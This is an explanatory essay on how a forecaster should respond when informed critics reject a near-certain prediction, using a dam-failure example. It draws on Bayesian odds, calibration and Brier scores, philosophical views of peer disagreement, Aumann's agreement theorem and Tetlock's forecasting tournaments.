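# Disagreement and Extreme Forecasts: Whether a Forecaster Should Move Toward Outside Critics

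## The question and the terms it needs

Forecasters who study rare or unprecedented events sometimes assign probabilities very close to 0 or 1, then find that informed people who have heard their reasons still disagree. Philosophers discuss how such disagreement should affect a person's beliefs in a field called the epistemology of disagreement. Forecasting researchers approach the problem by counting how often very confident predictions come true. The problem arose with the famine warnings of the 1960s, and it arises now in the dispute over whether advanced AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

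Suppose a dam safety specialist estimates a 99% probability that a large dam will burst within twenty years and kill many people. A dozen engineers from outside her group read her whole argument and put the probability at about 5%.

One question is what the critics' dissent is evidence of. It might point to a flaw in the forecaster's reasoning, to facts she lacks, or only to their having misunderstood her. Another is how far she should lower her forecast, whether to 98%, to 50%, or not at all. A third is whether anyone could have justified a figure like 99% on this subject.

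The last two questions are distinct, though easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) separates them with the case of Jack, who hears a bump in the night and concludes that there is an intruder in the house, although he owns three cats and two dogs and should know better. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder is downstairs. That inference is a sensible response to the search, but the resulting belief is still unreasonable. Likewise, the dam specialist could move her forecast exactly as far as her critics' dissent warrants and still arrive at a number that her evidence never supported.

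### Credence, odds and evidence

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with an author who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will live until his next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well. Here, two people disagree whenever their credences in a claim differ, so a colleague with a credence of 60% also disagrees with the specialist.

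Some people object that an event that can happen only once has no probability. Scott Alexander's essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* responds with the example of someone who suspects a coin is biased but doesn't know toward which side and has no record of its tosses. A credence of 50% in heads still seems right, because nothing the person knows favours either side.

Percentages are a poor guide to how much evidence a credence requires, and odds are a better one. *Weight of Evidence*, by the statistician I. J. Good, defines the odds on a claim with probability p as p/(1−p). The logarithm of the odds (log odds) puts them on an evenly spaced scale.

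| Credence | Odds | Log odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/99 | −2.0 |
| 5% | 1/19 | −1.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 99 | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 3.0 |

Raising a forecast from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by 9, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% multiplies them by about 10. The second step therefore takes slightly more evidence, although it covers less than one percentage point.

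New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Good reports that Alan Turing used this ratio in wartime codebreaking in 1941 and called it the "factor" in favour of a hypothesis. Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one third of the time. A six is twice as probable from the loaded die, so each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and any other face multiplies them by 4/5. From even odds, three sixes in a row bring the odds to 8 to 1, a credence of 89%. Seven bring them to 128 to 1, just over 99%. Three more multiply the odds by 8, as the first three did, and bring them to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%.

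On the log scale, the multiplication in Bayes' rule becomes addition, so the final log odds equal the starting log odds plus the weight of the new evidence. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends this form because it does not compress large differences near 0 and 1, as the probability scale does. Turing proposed measuring the weight of evidence in decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, so one deciban corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5/4. Good thought this was about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive.

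The specialist's odds are 99 to 1 and her critics' are 1 to 19, a difference of a factor of 1,881, or about 33 decibans. If both sides started from the same odds, their readings of the evidence differ by that factor. Even if each side is wrong by the same factor, each has misjudged the strength of the total evidence by a factor of more than 40. An error that large is hard to explain by rounding or temperament.

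The table is symmetrical around 50%, so giving a disaster a 1% chance means giving its absence 99%. People who argue about catastrophes often miss that near-certain safety is therefore as strong a claim as near-certain doom. An engineer who calls the specialist's forecast absurd, and if pressed would put the chance of disaster at 0.1%, has made a more extreme forecast than hers. The two claims can still need different amounts of evidence, depending on the starting odds. If one in ten comparable dams fails, the starting odds of failure are 1/9. Reaching 99% then takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 891, while reaching 1% takes a factor of only 11 in the other direction.

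### Starting points and track records

That "one in ten" is a base rate, which is how often something has happened among comparable past cases. Those cases are called the reference class, and much of the disagreement between a confident forecaster and her critics can come from choosing different classes. The specialist might count dams on the same kind of rock, while her critics might count all large dams, or all dams that an expert predicted would fail.

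Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a case that shows how much the choice of reference class can change a probability estimate. A thousand people attended a rodeo and only ten paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if he is counted as an attendee, 10% as a former Boy Scout and 33% as a Canadian. Narrowing the class to people identical to Alfred in every respect does not help, because it would contain only him.

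Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks for anyone who makes many predictions. When two models disagree about a large share of cases, checking how those cases turned out can show that at least one of the models is wrong. They offer no such remedy for a single forecast of a one-time event, such as the dam bursting.

With many forecasts, one can check whether they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims given a 90% probability come true, for example. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way. It rained half the time when the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they had put it below 20%. Brier split the forecasts into five bands, so each figure rests on few cases, but the high forecasts show the kind of overconfidence to worry about in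 the dam specialist.

Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell wet days from dry ones. The percentage of forecasts that are correct is also a misleading measure. The meteorologist Allan Murphy reports that in 1884 a Sergeant Finley of the U.S. Army Signal Corps published tornado forecasts that were more than 95% correct. Because tornadoes are rare, someone who always forecast "no tornado" would also be right nearly all the time.

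The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. In its modern form, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, it is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2, so its scores are twice the modern ones. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. On the modern scale, the actual forecasts scored about 0.10, and always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.21.

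The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest about their confidence. The psychologist J. Frank Yates uses the standard term "proper" for scoring rules whose structure should discourage hedging, and the Brier score is one of them. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them "is fooling nobody but himself". Someone who is 90% sure can expect a score of 0.09 by stating 90%, and 0.10 by claiming certainty.

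At the very top of the scale, though, the score barely distinguishes between forecasts. A correct forecast of 99% adds 0.0001 to the score, and a correct forecast of 99.9% adds a hundredth of that. We would need at least hundreds of such forecasts to distinguish a person who errs once in a hundred from one who errs once in a thousand. No specialist in catastrophes has a record that long on catastrophes, so we have to judge whether her 99% is justified partly from how other people's extreme forecasts on other subjects turned out.

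### Who the critics are

The philosopher Michel Croce writes in *The Epistemology of Disagreement* that how a person should respond to dissent depends largely on how well placed each side was before they disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what makes someone well placed on a question, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent on it, distractions and bias. Two people rarely match on every item, and often neither can tell who is better placed overall. The term "outside critic" therefore covers people who differ widely in how well placed they are.

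One engineer may have evidence that the specialist lacks, such as drilling cores from the far bank. Until he shares the cores, his dissent is only indirect evidence of what they show. Once he does, she can weigh them directly. If a sound dam is ten times as likely as a doomed one to yield such cores, and they are independent of what she already knew, her odds of failure fall from 99 to 9.9 and her credence falls to 91%. He may also lack evidence that she has, in which case the exchange moves him instead.

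A colleague of his has the same measurements as the specialist but reads them differently. His dissent adds no new fact about the dam, but it does indicate that one of two competent people has made a serious mistake. Philosophers disagree about how much that alone should change her view. Defenders of conciliation say she should move substantially toward the view of an equal, while defenders of steadfastness say she may rationally keep her own.

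Many more critics outside the dozen will not have studied the argument, or will have heard only a summary. Their doubts are weak evidence about whether any particular step in it holds, but may still be some evidence about the starting odds, because a person can know how predictions of this sort usually turn out without studying this one.

Some critics repeat other critics. If ten of the twelve engineers formed their view by asking the eleventh, the specialist faces something closer to two opinions than twelve. For the same reason, agreement among people who reached their views independently may count for more than agreement among people with a shared background, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The same reasoning applies to the specialist's supporters, who may have learned the subject from her.

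The philosopher David Christensen describes someone who thinks casually about a claim for ten minutes and accepts it, then learns that a thousand people, most of them cleverer and better informed, have thought about it at length and have independently and unanimously rejected it. This person should give the claim up. The dam specialist is in a far stronger position, and she faces only twelve engineers, but the example shows that she should ask how many critics there are, how well they know the evidence, how long they spent on it and whether they reached their views independently.

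A forecaster who is nearly certain will find it especially hard to answer those questions fairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who is very confident that global warming is happening and considers an acquaintance, Taylor, as likely as himself to judge the matter correctly. When asked what he would think if Taylor denied it, he says Taylor would almost certainly be wrong. Danny and Janice, by contrast, are students who have often disagreed about homework answers. Each was right in 40% of those disagreements, and both were wrong in the other 20%. When they disagree again, Danny has no reason to favour his own answer. He can rely on their record, whereas the man who discounts Taylor has only his confidence in the disputed claim. The dam specialist has no such record with her critics either. If she rates them poorly, she should be able to give a reason other than their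 rejection of her 99% forecast.

A minister who has to decide about the dam cannot check the engineering. For people in this position, the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed five sources of evidence about who the experts are: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of further experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Track records are probably the hardest for an interested party to misrepresent, but they are also the scarcest of the five when a disaster has no precedent.

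### Belief and action

The minister may not need to settle the dispute before acting. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's cases, a doctor named Laksha has to choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient, and she and her colleagues agree that the two options are about equally good, as far as anyone can tell. She can suspend judgment about which treatment is better, but she still has to choose one, because waiting is a decision not to operate.

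The right decision depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Suppose the dam's collapse would cost 1,000 million, and engineers could prevent it either through close monitoring, which costs 10 million, or by draining the reservoir permanently, which costs 300 million. Counting only expected costs, monitoring is worth paying for at any credence above 1%, so the specialist and her critics should both want it. If monitoring were unavailable, draining would be worthwhile only above 30%, so it would be justified at a credence of 99% but not at 5%.

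Agreement on a precaution is therefore weak evidence of agreement in belief. An engineer can vote for monitoring without thinking the dam will probably burst, and the specialist can settle for monitoring because it is all she can get, without lowering her credence. She might also drop to 60% after learning what the engineers think, but continue to defend her argument in public and work on it. Whether a credence is rational is a separate question from whether an idea deserves an advocate, and a field may learn more from a dispute if somebody keeps making the case.

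## Two diners and a bill: how much an equal's disagreement should count

The dam specialist's most troublesome critic is the engineer who has the same measurements, has read the same argument and is about as skilled as she is. Philosophers call such a person an epistemic peer. They usually study how much a peer's disagreement should count by starting with a case where little is at stake and both people have a known record.

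### The bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends at a restaurant who agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them (call them Ana and Ben) do the sum in their heads. Ana is highly confident that each person owes $43, and Ben is just as confident that it is $45. At many past dinners they have usually agreed, and when they haven't, each has been right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has had more wine than the other. Christensen thinks Ana should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

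Suppose Ana and Ben each get one sum in a hundred wrong, independently of each other. Before Ben speaks, Ana should be 99% confident in $43. Once they disagree, the relevant record is how often she is right when they disagree. Ana is right and Ben wrong in 0.99 × 0.01 of all cases, Ben is right and Ana wrong in exactly as many, and very occasionally both are wrong. Her confidence should therefore fall from 99% to just under 50%.

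Ana could reply that she has gone through her own reasoning and found it convincing, which she cannot say of Ben's. Christensen answers with two weather forecasters who have equal records, study the same data, and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. Before they started, both would have said that if they disagreed, each was equally likely to be the one who was wrong. They also knew that each would by then have an argument that seemed convincing. So having such an argument gives neither of them new evidence about who is wrong.

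Christensen then changes the example so that Ben announces $450 a head, which is more than the whole table owes. Ana can now keep nearly all her confidence. Christensen uses a lottery to show that her certainty that $450 is wrong is not enough to justify this. The lottery has a million tickets, each printed with three numbers that the holder must add to get the number entered in the draw. Ana adds the numbers on Ben's ticket, finds that the total doesn't match the winning number in the newspaper, and is extremely confident that he has lost. Ben adds them and says he has won. Unless he is joking, her confidence should fall a long way, because one of them has added wrongly and it could easily be her.

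Ana relies on more than her addition when she rejects Ben's answer of $450. She knows that no share can exceed the total, and this check is far less prone to error than mental arithmetic. Ben almost certainly didn't make the check. Ana would have rejected $450 for the same reason if she had calculated it herself.

### When both sides say "absurd"

An engineer who calls the specialist's 99% absurd is claiming to be in Ana's position when she heard $450. The specialist makes the same claim if she says nobody who understood the rock could believe 5%.

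*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) gives a rule that covers both the easy case and the hard one. Ana's probability that she is right should equal the probability she would have given, before doing the sum, to being right in a disagreement of this kind. The description of the disagreement can include how much coffee each person drank, how confident each felt, and how absurd each finds the other's answer. It cannot include the detailed steps of the disputed reasoning, because then she would have to do the sum to describe the disagreement.

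Suppose that in 20 past disagreements Ana found Ben's answer ridiculous while Ben had no strong reaction to hers, and Ana was right in 18 of them. The next time this happens, she can be 90% confident that she is right. Now suppose that in 20 others each found the other's answer ridiculous, and each was right in ten. In these cases, her reaction is no evidence that she is right, and she should be 50% confident. Elga accepts that if two people have often thought each other's answers insane, and each has had to back down about half the time, neither should favour their own answer when it happens again.

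Forecasters and their critics seldom have such a record. Without one, the fact that each side finds the other's view incredible is no reason to favor either. It does suggest that their disagreement comes from something larger than a calculation error, such as different evidence or different understandings of the claim.

A charge of absurdity carries more weight when it is backed by a check like Ana's, which both sides accept and which is more reliable than the disputed argument. Suppose the specialist's argument requires five things to happen, and she gives each a 90% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Her own figures then give only a 59% chance of a burst by that route. An engineer who points this out has caught an error like the $450. But if the engineer says only that dams rarely burst, that is a point about the starting odds, which the specialist may already have taken into account.

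Even philosophers who favour giving peers equal weight disagree about why Ana can dismiss the $450. In *A vindication of the equal-weight view*, Bogardus (2009) finds both Christensen's and Elga's explanations of such cases inadequate.

### Equal weight, suspended judgment and the right reasons

Elga calls his position the equal weight view. His main argument for it is that favouring one's own judgment over a peer's leads to absurd conclusions. Suppose two friends watch a long series of horse races and note down each winner, but never learn the official results. Suppose also that whenever they disagree, one of them is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right. After 100 disagreements, she should expect to have been right in about 70, and she can be over 99.9% confident that she was right more often than her friend. She could then conclude that she is the better judge of races without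 checking a single result. Elga thinks this would be absurd even if she really were the better judge.

The philosopher Richard Feldman reached a similar conclusion in terms of belief instead of credence. In a passage quoted in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011), he considers someone equally sensible and careful who has reviewed the same information and come to the opposite conclusion. He holds that the two views are not both reasonable and that one's own has no special standing. Since nothing else favours either view, he concludes that both people should suspend judgment.

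Kelly points out that the advice to suspend judgment is hard to apply when the two sides are not exact opposites. If an atheist meets an agnostic, suspending judgment means adopting the agnostic's view. Forecasters face the same difficulty, because a specialist who has to state a probability cannot suspend judgment. Answering 50% would not be neutral either, since a 50% chance that a dam will fail would alarm the people living below it.

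Kelly at first held the opposite view to Feldman's. In a 2005 paper, which Elga quotes, he argued that what each party should believe typically depends on who has evaluated the evidence correctly. Elga calls this the right-reasons view. If the numbers on the bill support $43, Ana can keep her answer and Ben should change his.

Christensen replies that this reasoning would also let an ordinary diner who got $43 stay just as confident after 17 expert mental calculators all got $45, on the grounds that the only real question is what the numbers support. That would plainly be irrational, even if he happened to be right. Christensen also imagines a doctor who works out a patient's dose and then learns that someone had earlier given her a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such tasks. She must get the dose checked, because she cannot tell whether she is in the other 1%.

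Kelly's later position, the total evidence view, gives some weight to both the original evidence and the disagreement. He imagines two people who share evidence that supports a credence of 20% in some claim. One correctly arrives at 20%, and the other arrives at 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly accepts that the person who was right may have to raise her credence somewhat, but he finds it implausible that she has to move as far as the person who misread the evidence, because the original evidence still supports her answer.

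The total evidence view may be the right account of what the evidence supports, but the dam specialist would have trouble following it. Under it, she should move only a little if she has read the evidence correctly and a long way if she has misread it, but she and the engineers each think their own reading is correct. The view is most useful to someone who can look at the measurements again or ask a third person to.

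### Judging critics without the disputed argument

Most of this dispute depends on whether someone judging how reliable a critic is on an issue can use her own reasoning about that issue. Christensen puts this question at the centre of the debate in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. He says she can't, and calls this requirement Independence. Without it, the specialist could dismiss the engineers just for denying that the dam will burst, as the man in the global warming example dismissed Taylor. A novice could dismiss a whole profession the same way.

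Few people argue so crudely, but a more respectable version is common. The specialist says she listens to anyone who understands the argument, but she takes rejecting it as a sign of not understanding it. This excludes every critic, so everyone she counts agrees with her, and their agreement looks like expert consensus. She would have got the same consensus if her argument had been bad, so it is no evidence that the argument is good. The engineers could do the same by deciding that anyone who accepts a 99% forecast is not a serious engineer.

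She could protect herself by writing down, before she circulates the paper, whose opinion she would trust on it and how likely she thinks each person is to get it right. If she names twelve engineers and ten of them estimate 5%, she cannot then decide that those ten were never competent.

Under Independence, she can still discount a critic for reasons that do not rely on her being right about the dam, such as haste, bias or a poor record. Another such reason is that he misdescribes what she claims, provided that someone who does not share her conclusion could see the mistake by comparing his description with her text.

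Someone can stay extremely confident when a peer disagrees without breaking the rule. Christensen adapts an example from other philosophers in which Ana works out the bill on paper, checks it, and repeats it several times on a calculator she knows to be reliable, getting $43 every time. Ben appears to have done the same, but announces $45. Two people who really did all that would almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. One of them may be joking, drunk or only pretending to check. Ana can stay confident because she can rule out most of these possibilities for herself but not for Ben. She could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill.

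This describes a nearly certain forecaster only if competent people who use her method almost never disagree. Long arguments about unprecedented disasters don't meet that condition. When two people disagree about one, the most likely explanation is that one of them made an ordinary error of judgment, and she is no better able than Ben to rule out having made it.

Christensen uses almanacs to show that the pattern of disagreement also matters. Suppose 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate, and the other 1%, from a bad publisher, are 1% accurate. Ana knows hers is one of the good ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts hers on one fact, her confidence in that fact should fall sharply. If it contradicts hers on 17 facts in a row, she should conclude that the stranger has a bad almanac and go back to trusting her own.

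His figures also allow a comparison with a case in which several strangers' almanacs all contradict Ana's on the same fact. The table gives the probability that her almanac is right about the first fact in dispute, assuming that every entry is either true or false and that the almanacs err independently.

| Number of contradictions | One stranger's almanac, on different facts | Different strangers' almanacs, all on the same fact |
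|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 93% | 4% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.1% |

The specialist has reason to doubt her forecast when several critics independently reject it but agree with her about most of engineering, whereas she has reason to doubt a critic who disagrees with her about everything in the field. Real critics are rarely as independent of one another as the almanacs in the table, so their disagreement should usually move her less than the right-hand column suggests.

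### Objections to conciliation

On the equal weight view, peers who disagree should move toward each other. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, argues that anyone who accepts this view has to become less confident of it, because many of their peers reject it. Its defenders might reply that these peers are good philosophers with a blind spot about disagreement. Weatherson grants that experts can have such blind spots, but says that defenders of equal weight cannot use this reply. Under Elga's rule, they must judge their opponents by how reliable those opponents seemed before anyone thought the question through.

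Christensen accepts the consequence. He writes that if half of his philosophical peers read his paper carefully and remain unconvinced, and nothing independent suggests that the mistake is theirs, he should become less confident of its conclusions. But Elga later argued in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010) that any coherent policy for weighing opinions has to exempt itself from its own advice, because otherwise it could recommend a rival policy with contrary instructions.

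Elga's exemption is convenient, and a steadfast philosopher could claim one too. But the specialist can set her forecast without settling the issue. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she should drop to 50% and that she can stay at 99%. Averaging the two puts her at about 75%, which lowers her odds from 99:1 to about 3:1. To keep an extreme forecast that her peers reject, she has to be nearly certain that steadfastness is correct, and philosophers disagree about that too.

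Kelly objects that conciliation disregards the original evidence. He describes two peers whose evidence supports a credence of 30%. Both misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%, and they split the difference at 80%. If the equal weight view says that 80% is then the reasonable credence for them, they have made a bad belief rational just by telling each other their credences. A defender could answer that splitting the difference is necessary for a reasonable belief but not sufficient. Kelly replies that this creates a new problem for the peers at 20% and 80%. After they talk, both have the same evidence and the same credence of 50%, yet only one of them would be reasonable.

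Christensen agrees with the defender's answer. A principle about how to respond to one piece of evidence, the peer's dissent, cannot be expected to correct every other mistake a person has made. The two peers who meet at 80% have responded properly to each other's opinions, but they have not corrected their other mistakes.

He also denies that the peers who meet at 50% are in the same position as a bystander. He imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that damages people's algebra without their noticing. Learning that he had a 50% chance of getting the drug should make him doubt his own answer to an algebra problem, but it gives a bystander solving the same problem no reason to doubt hers. Similarly, the disagreement of the peer at 80% is evidence to the peer at 20% that she may have made a mistake. She cannot check her reasoning by noting that she agrees with it. But a bystander who read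 the evidence correctly could count her opinion as support for that reading, and so should end up below 50%.

Critics also say that perfect peers hardly exist beyond simple cases like splitting a bill. Two engineers never have exactly the same training, evidence and ability, so a rule about peers might apply to nobody. Christensen answers with a doctor who gives one diagnosis a 65% probability and another 35%, while her colleague reverses the figures. If the colleague is slightly more reliable, the doctor should treat the patient for the second diagnosis. It would be strange if that small advantage required her to move more than halfway, while exact equality let her stay where she was. She should also move toward a slightly less reliable colleague, though not as far.

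The specialist's decision is harder when she has no idea how reliable the critic is. Christensen imagines a man in a tinfoil hat who says that Elvis appeared in his breakfast waffle and that nearly everyone is deluded. He disputes so much that people have almost no undisputed beliefs left with which to judge his reliability. If they had to give way unless they had independent reason to think themselves more reliable, he could force them to doubt everything. Christensen therefore suggests that people should give way only to the extent that they have good independent reason to think the other person is about as reliable as they are. Under this rule, the specialist should move less toward a critic who rejects her entire picture of geology than toward one who accepts nearly all of it but rejects one inference.

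The specialist should not conclude from this that an eccentric picture makes her safe from criticism. The more eccentric it is, the more of it every critic will reject, and the less neutral ground will remain. But Christensen says of a similar case that a person usually still knows a good deal about her opponent, such as whether he is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. The specialist can find out all that about the engineers without agreeing with them on geology.

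Finally, she might say that reasonable people can weigh the same evidence differently. Kelly finds this plausible for small differences. If one person is at 70% and another is slightly lower, he sees no reason why both can't be reasonable, or why either should move. Christensen used to think that the case for conciliation depended heavily on denying that reasonable people can differ in this way, but he told the interview site 3:16 that he now regards the two issues as mostly separate. Allowing for such differences is little help to someone at 99% whose critics are at 5%. Christensen wrote in 2007 that even if a range of opinions is rational, two opinions so far apart that they would barely both fit within it are some evidence that at least one lies outside.

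### Why disagreements last

Disputes between well-informed people would be short if each side moved toward the other whenever they talked. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, such disputes would end in full agreement.

*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) summarises Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two rational agents must have identical credences in an event if they began with a common prior and their present credences are common knowledge. A common prior means they assigned the same probabilities to everything before either learned anything privately. Common knowledge means each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. They do not have to share their evidence.

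The proof averages over the situations that Ana and Ben's common knowledge leaves open. If it is common knowledge that Ana's credence is 70%, her private information puts her at 70% in each of those situations. The probability of the event given only the common knowledge is the average across them, so it must also be 70%. If Ben's credence is common knowledge too, the same averaging must give his credence. Both averages use the same prior and the same common knowledge, so the two credences are equal.

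In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed how people could reach this point by talking. Suppose two people have a common prior, and there are only finitely many things each could have learned. If they take turns stating their credences, and each learns from what the other states, they will agree after a finite number of turns.

In a simple example, someone draws one of nine cards numbered 1 to 9, and Ana and Ben want to know whether its number is either 3 or 4. Both know that Ana will be told whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and that Ben will be told whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. The card is the 1.

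Ana learns that the card is from 1 to 3 and says one third. Ben learns that it is from 1 to 4 and says one half, so Ana can infer that the card is no higher than 4. If she had been told 4 to 6, she would now know that it was the 4 and would say 100%. Instead she says one third again, so Ben infers that it isn't the 4 and also moves to one third.

Ben changed his mind when Ana repeated herself, because he knew she would have said something else if her information had been different. But the engineers learn nothing from the dam specialist's persistence if she would answer 99% whatever they told her.

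Since informed people keep disagreeing, at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argued in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004) that typical disagreements come from random influences on belief, together with each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others. People criticise this belief when they see it in someone else. Cowen and Hanson concluded that most disagreement is dishonest, meaning that people fall short of their own standards, often without knowing it.

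Part of this conclusion depends on whether people can rationally have different priors, and many Bayesians think they can. The specialist and her critics may have started with different beliefs about how often dams on such rock fail, in which case Aumann's theorem does not apply to them. Hanson has argued that having different priors does not settle the disagreement, because each side must then explain why the process that produced its own prior was more trustworthy. Elga notes that his rule is close to Hanson's, because it also requires people to reason from a standpoint before the dispute.

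The common-knowledge condition usually fails too. The engineers may not know whether the specialist really believes 99% or is exaggerating to get the dam repaired. She may suspect that some of them privately think 20% and say 5% to avoid a panic. People also make errors when they update, which is why Ana and Ben can disagree about a sum even though neither has any private information.

More evidence may not resolve the disagreement either. Freeborn and colleagues describe models in which Bayesians disagree more about a claim after seeing the same data, because they began with different background beliefs. This can happen even when they agree on how reliable the evidence is and on how their beliefs depend on one another. If the dam survives a record flood, an engineer who trusts its foundations will take this as proof of its strength, while the specialist, who believes that each flood widens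 a crack, may become more worried.

Freeborn and colleagues also used language models to label the tactics in replies from about 3,000 discussions on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a badge to anyone who changes it. Conceding points and showing empathy were associated with a higher chance of a badge. Challenging the poster's assumptions was associated with a lower chance, as were logical reasoning and evidence, though more weakly. These are correlations on one forum, and people may have argued more on topics where posters were harder to persuade. Still, they suggest that a forecaster should not conclude too much if her critics remain unpersuaded after a public debate, or if her audience is won over.

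Scientists differ in how they say they respond to dissent. For *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,367 people in early 2017, including climate scientists, climate policy experts, astrophysicists who study cosmic rays, students and university alumni. Respondents rated, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), whether learning that equally well-informed experts held significantly different opinions sometimes made them less confident in their own. Astrophysicists averaged 4.5, climate scientists 3.6 and climate policy experts 3.2.

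Another question was whether meeting an expert who rejected the field's dominant views usually made respondents wonder if that person was well informed. Climate scientists averaged 5.0 and astrophysicists 4.1. These are self-reports, and each group answered only about its own subject, so climate scientists might be more yielding about cosmic rays. Beebe and colleagues suggest that climate scientists may have grown wary because so many ideological pundits pose as experts in their field. That would be an independent reason to check a dissenter's credentials, but not to doubt a dissenter whose credentials have been confirmed.

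## Forecasting tournaments: how often "certain" and "impossible" forecasts are right

The dam specialist has no track record on disasters, so we have to use the records of other people who said they were certain instead. Psychologists have collected such records since at least the 1970s, first with quiz questions in laboratories and later with real forecasts about world politics.

*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a series of experiments that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in 1977 on how often people are right when they are virtually certain of an answer. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, and those who were certain were wrong far more often than their certainty justified.

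Quiz questions may exaggerate the problem, because they are artificial and people rarely practise on them. According to the same textbook, little or no overconfidence is found in expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters, all of whom regularly find out whether they were right. People who forecast the collapse of dams or governments get much less feedback, and much later.

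### Experts on world politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years asking experts to forecast political and economic events, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election.

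According to a review of *Superforecasting*, which Tetlock later wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, the 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. About 15% of the events to which they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they called sure things did not happen. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports the same result but describes the first group as "impossible or nearly impossible". The Independent puts the number of predictions at around 28,000. Both counts are probably right, since each question produced three probabilities and a third of 82,361 is about 27,500.

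The scale may account for some of the failures. It moved in steps of 10 percentage points, so an expert who thought an outcome had a 4% chance had to answer either 0 or 10%. But even if every zero had stood for nearly 5%, only about one in twenty of these events should have happened. About one in seven did, so even an answer of 10% would have been too low.

The experts' certainty still carried some information. If the three outcomes start out equally likely, the odds of each are 1 to 2. Outcomes that experts called certain happened 73% of the time, which is odds of 2.7 to 1, so an expert's certainty had a likelihood ratio of about 5. Knowledge that justified 99% confidence would have given a ratio of about 200.

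Experts' style of thinking affected their accuracy, but their years of experience and access to classified information did not. Tetlock described these styles with two labels borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while "foxes" know many small things and combine them, even when they conflict. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't.

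Foxes also learned more from surprises. When events went against them, foxes moved their probabilities about 59% as far as Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs about 19%, and some hedgehogs moved theirs the wrong way. Suppose the dam specialist's prediction about next year's seepage fails, and by her own stated assumptions she should now drop from 99% to 50%. A typical fox would drop to about 70%, and a typical hedgehog only to about 90%. Many of Tetlock's experts explained bad misses by saying they had almost been right. Sometimes that must have been true, but a forecaster who always says it can never learn that she was too certain.

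*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the confidence of Tetlock's experts exceeded their accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. The gap was more than 20 points for long-term forecasts inside their own field and about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside it. A dam specialist looking twenty years ahead is making the first kind of forecast. However, nobody trained Tetlock's experts to use probabilities or rewarded them for accuracy, and they seldom got quick or clear feedback.

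### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, began a tournament in which five research groups competed to forecast world events. After two years the Good Judgment Project, which included Tetlock, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups.

Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions, drawn from three years of the project's data. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. About a quarter had PhDs, but the project did not select them for expertise on the questions. The questions included whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope and whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Questions stayed open for 114 days on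 average, and forecasters could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. They received Brier scores throughout.

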